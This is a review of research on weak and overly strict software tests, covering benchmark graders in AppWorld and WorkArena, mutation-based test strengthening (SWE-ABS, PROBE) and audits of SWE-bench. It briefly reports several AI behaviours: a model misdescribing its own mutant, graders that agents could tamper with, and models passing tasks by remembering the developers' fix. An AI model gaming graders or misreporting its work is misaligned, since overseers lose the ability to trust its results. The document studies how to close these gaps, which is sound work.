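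Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from earlier repair systems, or 75 per cent. But 248 of those rejections were for a single bug in the image library libtiff. Most of those 248 patches came from one repair system, which the researchers let keep proposing patches as long as Opad rejected them. Opad also rejected the correct patch for that bug, so its rejections there are poor evidence that it can distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. Excluding that bug, it rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41 per cent.

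The correct libtiff patch failed because of another bug. The old program stopped early, while the patched one continued until an outdated assertion in libtiff's own code made it crash. Opad rejected two other correct patches for similar reasons. A crash is evidence of a fault, but the patch may have exposed the fault rather than caused it.

Crashes can reveal many planted faults, or mutants. When Schuler and Zeller removed every assertion from the test suites of seven projects, the suites still caught 54 per cent of the mutants they had caught before, mostly because the program raised an exception. Patches that already pass a project's tests probably crash less often than mutants, and patches A, B and C would not crash at all. Yang and colleagues found that, for some bugs, up to 40 per cent of the generated inputs might have exposed more wrong patches if Opad had been better at judging the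 output.

### Tasks graded by their final state

Patch B leaves out a change to stored data, but a program can also make an unwanted one. In some benchmarks, an agent operates software on someone's behalf and a grader then inspects the stored data. The grader has to check that the requested change took place and that nothing else changed.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests the graders of two such benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets tasks in the browser version of ServiceNow, a business software platform. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to leave out some work, enter a wrong value or add something nobody had requested. A grader's pass counted as a false acceptance only if a separate check of the stored data confirmed the error.

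The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks, three versions of each of 16 templates. To introduce an unrequested change, it repeated the last action that wrote data. The tests passed 39 of these runs, but in 33 of them the repeated action made no further change that the check could count. The other six were false acceptances, covering all three versions of two templates.

One of the two templates asks the agent to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run in Abrich's example sends three requests, and the edited run sends the last one twice. AppWorld's tests match each new request to an expected payment by recipient, so the duplicate merges with the original. The other template asks the agent to add songs to a queue, and its tests accept a song added twice.

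Abrich repaired both templates by asserting the exact number of new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, along with 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which the new assertion did not catch. In the refund tests, requiring exactly one ledger entry likewise catches both patch B and a patch that records each refund twice. A test that only looked for a matching entry would miss the duplicate entry.

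Agents sometimes repeat such actions. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents created payment requests in 249 runs and made the same request call twice in 29 of them. All 29 runs failed, so none earned undeserved credit. But three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and use a training set that includes the dinner task. These methods would give a run with a duplicate request the same reward as a correct run.

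WorkArena already had a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent fills in a field that the task did not mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs with an extra field. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no valid result.

Running the grader after every field entry caught all 12 runs that filled in the extra field first and all four that chose from a drop-down list last, but it missed all eight that filled in a text field or a link to another record last. The browser reports a change to such a field only when the user moves on to something else, and here the next action was to submit the form. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the grader rejected all 12 edited runs in the test and accepted the 12 correct ones.

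Neither grader wrongly accepted any run with missing or incorrect work. WorkArena passed nine runs that left a field out, but the field's default value was correct each time. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts are evidence that these gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. Abrich also cites a study by another researcher, who altered the final data of correct runs in three benchmarks. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all unrequested changes.

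A more general remedy is to compare all the stored data with the expected final state, as the benchmark τ-bench does. This catches any unrequested change, but it needs exceptions for values that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps, and for tasks with more than one acceptable result.

### When the tests need a new input instead

A new assertion can help only if an existing test makes the code behave incorrectly. Rahman and colleagues examined 12,822 surviving mutants in 11 Java projects. In 53 per cent of them, the altered condition gave the same result as the original in every test, so no assertion could have exposed the change. In the other 47 per cent, the program took a different path but the tests still passed.

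Many of the mutants in that second group may need a new input too. The researchers inspected 22 branch outcomes that they had reversed without any test failing. In 11 cases, only a different input would have revealed the change. In eight, the change affected no result that mattered. In only two did the change have a visible effect that the tests failed to check, and the last case was a measurement error. The sample is small, but it suggests that adding assertions to existing tests will often not be enough.

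Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, traced the same distinction in a small system they built for the purpose. The system rebuilds a chat between a user and an AI agent from messages that may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order. They wrote 11 checks, many of them metamorphic relations. One requires that receiving a message a second time leaves the chat unchanged. Each check runs on a fixture, which is a fixed sequence of events.

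The correct program passed the checks, and a version containing all the intended faults failed them. These two results are often the only evidence offered for such a suite. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that discards repeated events, the program still passed all 11 checks. Each repeated event in the fixtures had its old sequence number, so a separate rule that rejects old numbers rejected it anyway.

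Xu and Tao added a twelfth check for this fault and froze the suite. Someone who had not seen the fixtures then specified ten new mutants, and the suite killed five of them. To find out why the other five survived, Xu and Tao compared each mutant's internal data with the correct program's after every step.

The tests never activated three of the five surviving faults. One mutant ignored case when it compared chat identifiers, but no fixture contained two identifiers that differed only in case. The mutant therefore did exactly what the correct program did, as patch A does on day 10.

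The other two faults corrupted internal data that no check covered, as patch B does with the ledger. In one of them, the code was supposed to keep a record of every event it had received but kept only the latest. The error would become visible if an old event arrived again after a different one, but no fixture included that sequence. For these two faults, Xu and Tao could have either given the checks access to the internal data or added inputs that exposed the error.

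They chose new inputs for all five and left the assertions as they were. Before writing the inputs, they recorded which fault each one should expose. All five predictions were correct, and the correct program still passed every check. But they designed the inputs after studying these survivors, so killing all ten mutants does not show how the suite would do against new mutants.

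## Using plausible wrong patches to find gaps in the tests

Two systems from 2026, SWE-ABS and PROBE, strengthen a repository's tests by altering the correct reference patch so that it is wrong but still passes the existing tests. They then write a test that the reference patch passes and the altered patch fails. This gives the test writer a specific mistake to catch, whereas a coverage report shows only which lines no test has run. The method also works before any agent has attempted the task, unlike UTBoost's comparison of agents' patches.

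The Django password task shows how it works. The line that matters in the reference patch sets an environment variable:

```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)
```

A mutant that stores `passwd` without converting it to a string would pass the original test, which uses only string passwords. If the password is the number 123456, the reference patch stores the string "123456", but the mutant stores a number, which Python does not allow in an environment variable. The reference patch passes a test with that password, while the mutant and the 25 agents' patches that left out the conversion fail it.

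SWE-ABS (Yu et al.) presents this task as an example of a gap in coverage, but a coverage report on the reference patch would not flag the line above, because a test with a string password runs it. The mutant shows which input the tests are missing.

### Fixed edits and edits by a language model

Mutation testing, the practice of checking tests with mutants, dates from the 1970s. Traditional tools take their edits from a fixed list, such as changing `<=` to `<`, replacing `and` with `or`, or making a function return nothing. These edits are easy to generate, but they don't take the program's purpose into account. Many of the mutants crash or fail the simplest test, so they reveal little about subtle gaps.

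A language model can read the issue and make a mistake that a developer might make. One task in Astropy, an astronomy library, concerns a file format that marks missing values with "NO". The library should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case, so the reference patch converts it to capitals before comparing. The model in SWE-ABS wrote a mutant that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and none of the tests included "No". The mutant replaces the conversion with a second comparison, which a tool with a fixed list of edits would be unlikely to do.

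Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* that a model given no examples, or the same few each time, tends to write mutants that are generic, repetitive or unable to compile. They get better results by choosing examples to suit the code and by fine-tuning the model for the task.

Whether the model can see the existing tests matters even more. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave five models the problem statement and a correct solution for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks. Each model had one attempt to write a subtle bug, without running any code. In one version of the experiment, it also saw the original tests and had to write a bug that they would miss. A mutant succeeded if it passed the original tests and failed at least one of the many extra tests in EvalPlus.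 The table shows the share of mutants that succeeded.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional tool with fixed edits | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| A language model that sees no tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| A language model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

When the models saw the tests, they wasted far fewer attempts on bugs that the original tests already caught. The bugs they found were no subtler, since a successful mutant failed a similar share of the extra tests in all three cases. Fixed edits were still the cheapest way to find a fault, because a tool can make thousands of them for the price of one model query.

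Kiele and colleagues cite an earlier study where adding the tests to the prompt made the mutants slightly worse. They suspect that the earlier prompt only included the tests, whereas they told the model to evade them. In both SWE-ABS and PROBE, the model receives the tests along with a request for a patch that passes them.

A model can also write tests that kill surviving mutants. MUTGEN, the system described in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), gives a model the surviving mutants, collects new tests and repeats. On Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, its tests killed 89.5 per cent of 1,144 mutants. Those mutants came from applying a fixed list of edits to small functions.

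Catching mutants with tests is much harder in repository code and when the mutants are more deceptive. *SWE-Mutation* evaluates how well models write tests, using 2,636 mutants of correct solutions to 800 tasks. The mutants are designed to escape detection by a test suite, and DeepSeek-V3.1's tests had a detection rate of only 36 per cent. In *SWE-Mutation*, the model doesn't see the mutant its tests have to catch, whereas SWE-ABS and PROBE show the model both the mutant and the reference patch.

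### Mutants that are not wrong

A mutant can survive even when the tests have no gap. An equivalent mutant has different code from the original but behaves the same on every allowed input, so no fair test can kill it. For example, if the refund function checked `paid != 0` instead of `paid > 0`, its behavior would not change, because a refund is never negative. A model that keeps trying to kill an equivalent mutant may end up testing an incidental detail of the code.

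Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5 to 20 per cent of mutants are equivalent. No program can identify them all, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable.

Other mutants behave differently without being wrong, like the one that records a refund of zero in the ledger. A system that strengthens a benchmark therefore has to show that a mutant breaks the requirement, not just that it behaves differently.

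The model's description of its own mutant is also unreliable. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model said it had made major and minor grid lines depend on a single setting, but its patch was identical to the reference patch except for a missing comment.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

SWE-ABS works through each task in six steps, with GPT-5 as the default model:

1. **Initial tests.** An agent reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It writes a wider set of tests, including unusual cases, and runs them on the reference patch until they pass.
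2. **Removing dependence on the reference patch.** The agent looks through its tests for exact error messages, for a required order that the issue doesn't mention, and for other incidental details. It rewrites the tests that depend on them.
3. **Coverage.** The system slices the reference patch to find the relevant lines, and the agent adds tests for any that no test runs.
4. **Mutants.** The agent writes up to two mutants per task. It has to explain why each one is wrong and why the tests miss it, then run the tests and revise the mutant until it passes. Changes to comments, pure rewrites and code that never runs are not allowed.
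5. **Filtering.** Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch.
6. **Repair.** The agent makes the tests stricter where a wrong mutant passes and looser where an equivalent one fails.

The last step has a compact definition. Let *g* be the reference patch, *W* the set of relevant mutants that the vote found to be wrong, and *E* the set that it found to be equivalent. The finished tests *T* should meet three conditions:

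- *T* accepts *g*
- *T* rejects every mutant in *W*
- *T* accepts every mutant in *E*

The third condition makes good use of equivalent mutants, which a traditional tool would discard. An equivalent mutant is a second correct program, so a test that fails it must be too strict. But with at most two mutants per task, *E* will often be empty. The mutants in *E* also closely resemble the reference patch, so the condition may miss a test that wrongly fails a solver's correct patch written differently.

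The models' vote on whether a mutant was equivalent matched a human's judgement for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. The vote is therefore a fairly reliable check on whether behaviour changed, but a weaker check on whether the new behaviour is wrong, since that depends on what the issue allows.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop of attack and repair to protect a grader against tampering.

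In another Astropy task, the second step loosened an overly strict test. The library stores measurements over time in a table whose first column must be called `time`, and the issue was about a misleading error message. One of the agent's tests required the whole message to match word for word. After the agent's review, the test checked only for the two column names and the phrases "expected", "found" and "first column".

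This is an improvement, but the test still favours the developers' wording. The message "the first column must be 'time', not 'flux'" is just as clear but would fail because it contains neither "expected" nor "found".

### What SWE-ABS did to the scores

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 per cent). The new tests rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, and Yu and colleagues count these tasks as strengthened. The agents' average score fell by 14.56 percentage points. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent and from first place to fifth.

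One rejected patch concerns the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a new record, so it should appear for users who have permission to add records, but Django was checking for permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, which hid the button from anyone who could add and view records but not change them. The original tests didn't include a user with those permissions.

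Another patch was for Sphinx, which generates documentation and sometimes has to turn parsed Python code back into text. The patch correctly removed the parentheses from `A[(1, 2)]` to give `A[1, 2]`. It also removed them from `A[()]`, leaving `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They found 46 with faulty logic, 29 that fixed only part of the problem, 13 that confused types such as strings and numbers, and 12 that mishandled boundary cases. These four categories cover all 100 patches, and none is for correct patches that the new tests wrongly failed, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many rejections were mistaken.

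All 30 agents changed rank. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 means the order is unchanged. But the agents' original scores lay within 8.4 points of one another, so a small difference in points lost could move an agent several places. Bloop climbed furthest, from 25th to 14th, and Yu and colleagues describe its patches as the most robust, although two other agents lost fewer points.

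The order was much more stable where the scores were further apart. The researchers tested 29 combinations of model and setting, all running in the same simple agent, with original scores from 8 to 74.4 per cent. None moved more than three places, and the correlation between the original and new rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is about 0.99. Stronger tests can change which of several close competitors comes first, but they revealed no large differences between these models that the weak tests had missed.

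### How much the mutants contributed

Yu and colleagues also measured the results after each stage:

| Tests added to the originals | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Initial and coverage tests | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Initial, coverage and mutant tests | 251 | 14.56 points |

The mutants added 53 tasks, many more than the coverage stage did. But about 70 per cent of the fall in scores came from the initial tests, which the agent wrote without using mutants. Showing a capable model the reference patch and asking it for broader tests is enough to expose most of what SWE-ABS finds.

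This comparison puts the mutants at a disadvantage because they came last and got credit only for gaps that the earlier tests had left open. If the mutants had come first, they might have exposed many of the same gaps as the initial tests.

The results were similar on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a hard benchmark on which the best agent had solved only 45.89 per cent of the tasks. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of the 150 (64.7 per cent), and the average score fell by 16.46 points. If scores on the sample were close to those on the whole benchmark, the new tests rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed, compared with a fifth on SWE-bench Verified.

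The share of strengthened tasks ranged from 49 of 65 in Python to 2 of 11 in TypeScript. The TypeScript sample is small, and its low share could mean that the original tests were better or that the model wrote weaker tests.

### Tests that required the reference patch's details

The automatic review in the second step missed many tests that depended on the reference patch. The researchers manually checked the new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 53 tasks with tests that required behaviour specific to the developers' fix. They removed or rewrote those tests before calculating the results above.

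In one of the 53 tasks, pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The reference patch displays the data safely and cuts it off after 42 characters. The issue didn't require a particular length, and the function the developers used for the fix normally allows 240. But one of the new tests failed any patch that showed more than 42 characters.

The filter for mutants should prevent this by classifying a mutant as irrelevant if it changes a value that the issue doesn't specify. But the initial tests never go through that filter, so a number such as 42 can get into them without any mutant being involved.

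These tasks have a large effect on the results:

| | All tasks, after correction | Without the 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened | 251 | 206 |
| Patches rejected | 2,184 | 1,683 |
| Average fall | 14.56 points | 11.22 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The 53 tasks are about a tenth of the benchmark and account for nearly a quarter of the rejected patches. Those rejections are only as reliable as the manual corrections. The remaining 11.22 points of the fall don't depend on those corrections.

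The SWE-ABS paper reports a false rejection rate of 10.6 per cent (53 of 500 tasks). Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a badly designed test, not the share of correct patches that fail. One bad test may fail twenty correct patches, or none if every solver happens to do what the developers did. The hand inspection also covered only SWE-bench Verified, so the results for SWE-bench Pro may include more mistaken rejections.

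### How PROBE makes its mutants

PROBE, by Li and colleagues, uses both fixed edits and a language model. It edits only the functions that the reference patch changes, or the changed lines if they are outside any function.

The fixed list has 32 edits taken from three existing Python tools. Some change conditions, for instance by making one always false or replacing `and` with `or`. Others change numbers, reverse a loop, cut a list short, return nothing or suppress an error. PROBE tries each edit ten times per task, each time in a suitable place picked at random.

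For the second kind of mutant, GPT-5-mini receives the issue, the reference patch and the tests. It writes ten variants per task, each of which should look like a developer's slightly wrong patch. Unlike a fixed edit, a variant can change several places together, such as a condition and the value that depends on it.

PROBE then discards duplicates and variants that change only comments, formatting or log messages. A language model screens out equivalent mutants. A last filter removes any variant that changes files the reference patch doesn't, or that only renames or moves code.

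The mutants that remained and passed every original test were distributed as follows:

| | Fixed edits | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving mutants | 209 | 1,915 |
| Tasks with at least one | 50 | 380 |

Together they cover 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77 per cent. The model produced far more survivors from far fewer attempts, which agrees with the results of Kiele and colleagues on small functions. In both groups, just over half of the survivors changed a condition. The most successful fixed edit, making a condition always false, accounts for 55 of the 209.

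### Three conditions for a new test

For each surviving mutant, the model explains how the mutant departs from the intended behaviour and whether the departure breaks the requirement in the issue. It then looks for an input that would show the difference and writes tests that use only the program's public functions. PROBE keeps a test if it meets three conditions:

1. The reference patch passes it.
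2. At least one surviving mutant fails it.
3. It doesn't depend on how the reference patch is written.

To check the third condition, PROBE rewrites the reference patch in ways that preserve its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, swapping the two sides of a comparison or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. A test that fails on any of these versions is too closely tied to how the code is written. A language model then looks for remaining tests that are specific to the developers' implementation.

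The rewrites can show when a test depends on the text of the code, but not when it depends on choices that appear in the results. Suppose PROBE had written a test requiring the refund function's ledger entry to equal `(10, 100)`. Every rewrite of the reference patch would store that same pair and pass the test, but patch D would fail because it records the refund in a different format. Only the final screening by the model could catch this test, and models make mistakes about what an issue requires.

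PROBE produced 1,316 candidate tests for 236 tasks. The checks for dependence on the reference patch removed 302 of them (23 per cent), leaving 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

PROBE produced no candidate test for 149 of the 385 tasks with a surviving mutant, which make up 77 per cent of the benchmark. Some of the mutants in those 149 tasks may be wrong in ways that are hard to trigger, and others may be equivalent mutants that the filters missed. The 211 tasks with a finished test, 42 per cent of the benchmark, are stronger evidence of gaps, because each has an input on which the reference patch and a mutant visibly differ.

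### The `urlize()` case and four kinds of gap

A mutant can contain a mistake that an agent might make. In the task about `escape()` and `urlize()`, for example, a correct patch has to change both functions. PROBE altered the `urlize()` part of the reference patch, and the resulting mutant still passed the tests, so the system added a test that sends a web address through both functions and checks the final link.

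An agent called Trae had written the patch that changed only `escape()`, and this patch failed the new test. PROBE had used the altered reference patch to write the test, not Trae's patch, but this was enough because both patches broke the same step.

To find out why mutants survive, Li and colleagues examined 77 tasks, a random fifth of those affected. They assigned each to one of the four patterns that they had found in the benchmark:

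| Gap in the tests | Tasks | An example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 (55.8%) | The test tries only one of several security settings for a database connection |
| A path that no test runs | 15 (19.5%) | The test covers a customised function but not the default |
| Weak assertions | 13 (16.9%) | The test checks what each page contains but not that it is a `Page` object |
| Missing environment | 6 (7.8%) | The test never starts with a password variable that is already set |

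Missing inputs outnumber weak assertions by more than three to one. By contrast, when Vera-Pérez and colleagues deleted function bodies, most of the deletions that the tests missed produced a wrong state that no test checked. Deleting a whole function body usually has an effect on any input, while a subtle change to a condition often affects only certain values.

The example in the last row comes from the Django password task. PROBE's mutant fails when `PGPASSWORD` is set before the program starts, a problem unrelated to converting a number to a string. The tests for this short patch therefore had at least two gaps, and a test aimed at one mutant may leave the other gap open.

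PROBE's tests average 5.18 assertions, compared with 2.31 for the developers' tests on the same tasks. They also raise line coverage of the edited functions from 40.8 to 51.6 per cent, which leaves nearly half of the lines untested. These untested lines matter less than untested lines in the patch itself would, because a long function may contain a lot of code unrelated to the issue.

### What PROBE did to the scores

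Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 patches that had passed before, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, 6.6 on average. In two more complete runs of PROBE, the average falls were 6.2 and 7.1 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of mutants.

Tests based on the model's mutants rejected 317 of the 329 patches. Only the remaining 12 required tests based on the fixed edits. The fixed edits need no model queries, so they may still be worth making, but they could not have replaced the model.

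The researchers inspected 66 of the rejected patches and judged them invalid, although they describe one rejection as ambiguous. In 36 cases, the new test used an input that the old ones lacked. In one scikit-learn task, for example, the original inputs gave the same answer whether the code rounded a number or cut off its decimals. In 27 cases, the new test followed the result through several functions, as in the `urlize()` task. In the other three, the new test checked an object after earlier operations had changed it.

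This is better evidence about false rejection than the error categories from SWE-ABS, because the researchers explicitly considered whether each rejection was fair. But they were judging their own system, and 66 patches are too few to rule out a small rate of mistakes.

PROBE also misses gaps that other methods find. When the researchers reran UTBoost on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329.

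### Why the two systems report different falls

SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.56 points and PROBE by 6.6. The choice of agents explains very little of this. Seven agents appear in both studies with identical original scores:

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
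| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE, earlier version | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

These seven agents' scores fell by an average of 7.3 points with PROBE and 14.8 with SWE-ABS. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code ranks first among the seven under PROBE but third under SWE-ABS, so neither ranking can be treated as the corrected one.

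The difference is probably mainly because SWE-ABS adds general tests before it makes any mutants. Those tests and the coverage tests alone account for 11.30 points of its average fall, while the mutant stage on its own added only 3.26 points. PROBE keeps a test only if it kills a surviving mutant, so a wrong patch can still pass the tests if its mistake resembles none of the mutants.

PROBE also drops any test that fails one of its checks, while SWE-ABS tries to repair such tests, sometimes by hand. The 53 tasks with tests corrected by hand contribute 3.34 points to SWE-ABS's average fall. Without them, the average fall is 11.22 points, still well above PROBE's.

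PROBE also used a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, while SWE-ABS used GPT-5. It is uncertain how much this matters, but replacing GPT-5 in SWE-ABS with the open model GLM-4.7 reduced the average fall from 19.40 to 15.93 points on a random sample of 50 tasks. Both models strengthened 31 of the 50 tasks.

Some of the extra rejections by SWE-ABS may also be mistakes. Wu and colleagues observe that when the patches stay the same, adding tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A test that is too strict can also lower the score, so the larger drop does not by itself show that the tests are better.

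Running both sets of tests on patches known to be correct would help settle the matter. *SWEPatchTest* has a large pool of patches labelled correct, but the labels come from the benchmarks' original tests, so the pool may include patches that SWE-ABS and PROBE were right to reject. A fair comparison needs people, preferably ones who built neither system, to judge the patches on which the two systems disagree.

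## When stronger tests reject correct patches

A stricter test catches more wrong patches, but it may also fail correct ones. In the refund example, a test that compares the ledger's entry with the pair `(10, 100)` fails patch D, which is correct but stores the entry in another format. However, a test that only counts the entries passes a patch that records the wrong amount.

A test can avoid both mistakes by going through the public interface, the functions that the rest of the shop's code uses. Suppose the code base has a function `total_refunded()` that adds up the amounts in the ledger, and patch D adapted it to the new format. A test can call `refund(100, 10)` and check that the total rises by 100. Patch D passes this test, but patch B fails because it records nothing, as does a patch that records 50. If patch D had changed the format without adapting `total_refunded()`, it would rightly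 fail too, because the shop's totals would no longer work.

### Tied to one implementation, or never requested

Some tests reject correct patches because they depend on how the developers wrote their fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a code checker whose companion tool draws class diagrams. The issue was a request for type hints to appear in the diagrams. The reference patch adds a helper called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, and the new tests import it by that name. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

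*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a subtler case, where a program's help text omitted an option. The only grading test calls the function `usage()` and looks for the option in the value it returns. In the original code, `usage()` prints the text and returns nothing. A patch that added the option to the printed text fixed what the user sees but failed the test.

Correct patches for the same bug can differ a great deal. In one Redis task in *SWEPatchTest*, scripts turned some numbers into scientific notation, which a database command rejected. One correct patch changes the scripting code, and another changes a number-conversion library in a different directory. A test that runs a script and checks the stored number accepts both.

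Other tests check for changes that the solver had no reason to make. A SymPy pull request fixed three issues with a root-finding function, but the benchmark's task description covers only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A test that uses only public functions can still require an arbitrary result. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a Django date field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the exact result `"0-0-0"`, so it rejects a patch that stops the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates.

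The remedy depends on the cause. If a test depends on a helper's name, someone can rewrite it to check the diagram. If it enforces an unstated requirement, the benchmark's builders have to remove the check or add the requirement to the task description. SWE-bench Pro's descriptions include lists of requirements and interfaces for this reason. Wu and colleagues point out that adding these lists also changes the task, because implementing a curated specification is different from solving the original issue.

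### What the two errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of submitted patches that are correct, *a* the share of wrong patches that pass, and *b* the share of correct patches that fail. The patches that pass are the correct ones that the tests accept, *p*(1 − *b*), and the wrong ones that they accept, (1 − *p*)*a*. The observed pass rate *o* is therefore

*o* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose that a benchmark's original tests have *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, and that strengthening them gives *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.30. Two models whose true shares of correct patches are 10 points apart would score as follows:

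| | Truly correct | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 52.0% | 42.8% |
| Model Y | 50% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Gap | 10 points | 7.0 points | 6.8 points |

Rearranging the formula explains the gaps:

*o* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

The measured difference between two models is their true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.70 with the original tests and 0.68 with the strengthened ones. Strengthening therefore makes models easier to compare only if it lowers *a* by more than it raises *b*. In this example, the new tests catch four-fifths of the wrong patches that used to pass, but they separate the two models slightly less well, and Model X's score moves further from its true value.

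False rejection matters more as models improve, because more of their patches are correct. If 90 of a model's 100 patches are correct, the original tests in this example fail 18 of them and pass only one of the 10 wrong ones. A perfect model could score no more than 1 − *b*, or 80 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both models have the same error rates, which may not be true. A model that saw the developers' fix in training can reproduce details that the tests require but the issue doesn't mention. Suppose 60 per cent of each model's patches are correct and *a* is 0.02 for both, but *b* is 0.30 for one and 0.10 for the other. They would score 42.8 and 54.8 per cent, a 12-point gap between equally good models.

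OpenAI found signs of this in its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions the parameter and the Django version that introduced it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

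The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

The screening in 2024, with three engineers per task, had missed these flaws.

The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct patches cause failures, so they are bound to be over-represented among those tasks. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the rate for the benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4 per cent. Some of those 362 probably have overly strict tests that o3 happened to pass, so the true rate is likely to be higher.

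For each of the 500 tasks, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The models had to list what the tests require, mark each requirement as settled or open, and, for each open one, describe a correct fix that would violate it. A task counted as too strict only if both models judged it so.

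On tasks where earlier evidence had settled whether the tests were too strict, the pair flagged 89 per cent of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4 per cent of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the error rates are probably higher for borderline tasks. On the full benchmark, the pair flagged 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. The 30 leading agents solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others.

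### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These then went through two separate reviews:

- **Agents with a human check.** AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark.
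- **Engineers.** Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30 per cent. The main problems were overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests require, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers agreed with the category the agents chose in 74 per cent of cases.

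The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review gave it to only 4.1 per cent. OpenAI notes that the engineers gave a single task several labels more often than the agents' review did, and concludes that the agents' review undercounted overlapping problems.

Both figures may be too low, because a weak test produces an ordinary pass, while an overly strict one produces a failed run that someone can investigate. The initial filter relied partly on records of failed runs, and neither review covered the 445 tasks it didn't flag. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 64.7 per cent of its SWE-bench Pro sample, though a test can have a gap without the task being "broken".

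Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of the best score, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Some of those broken tasks may have had tests that were too weak, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

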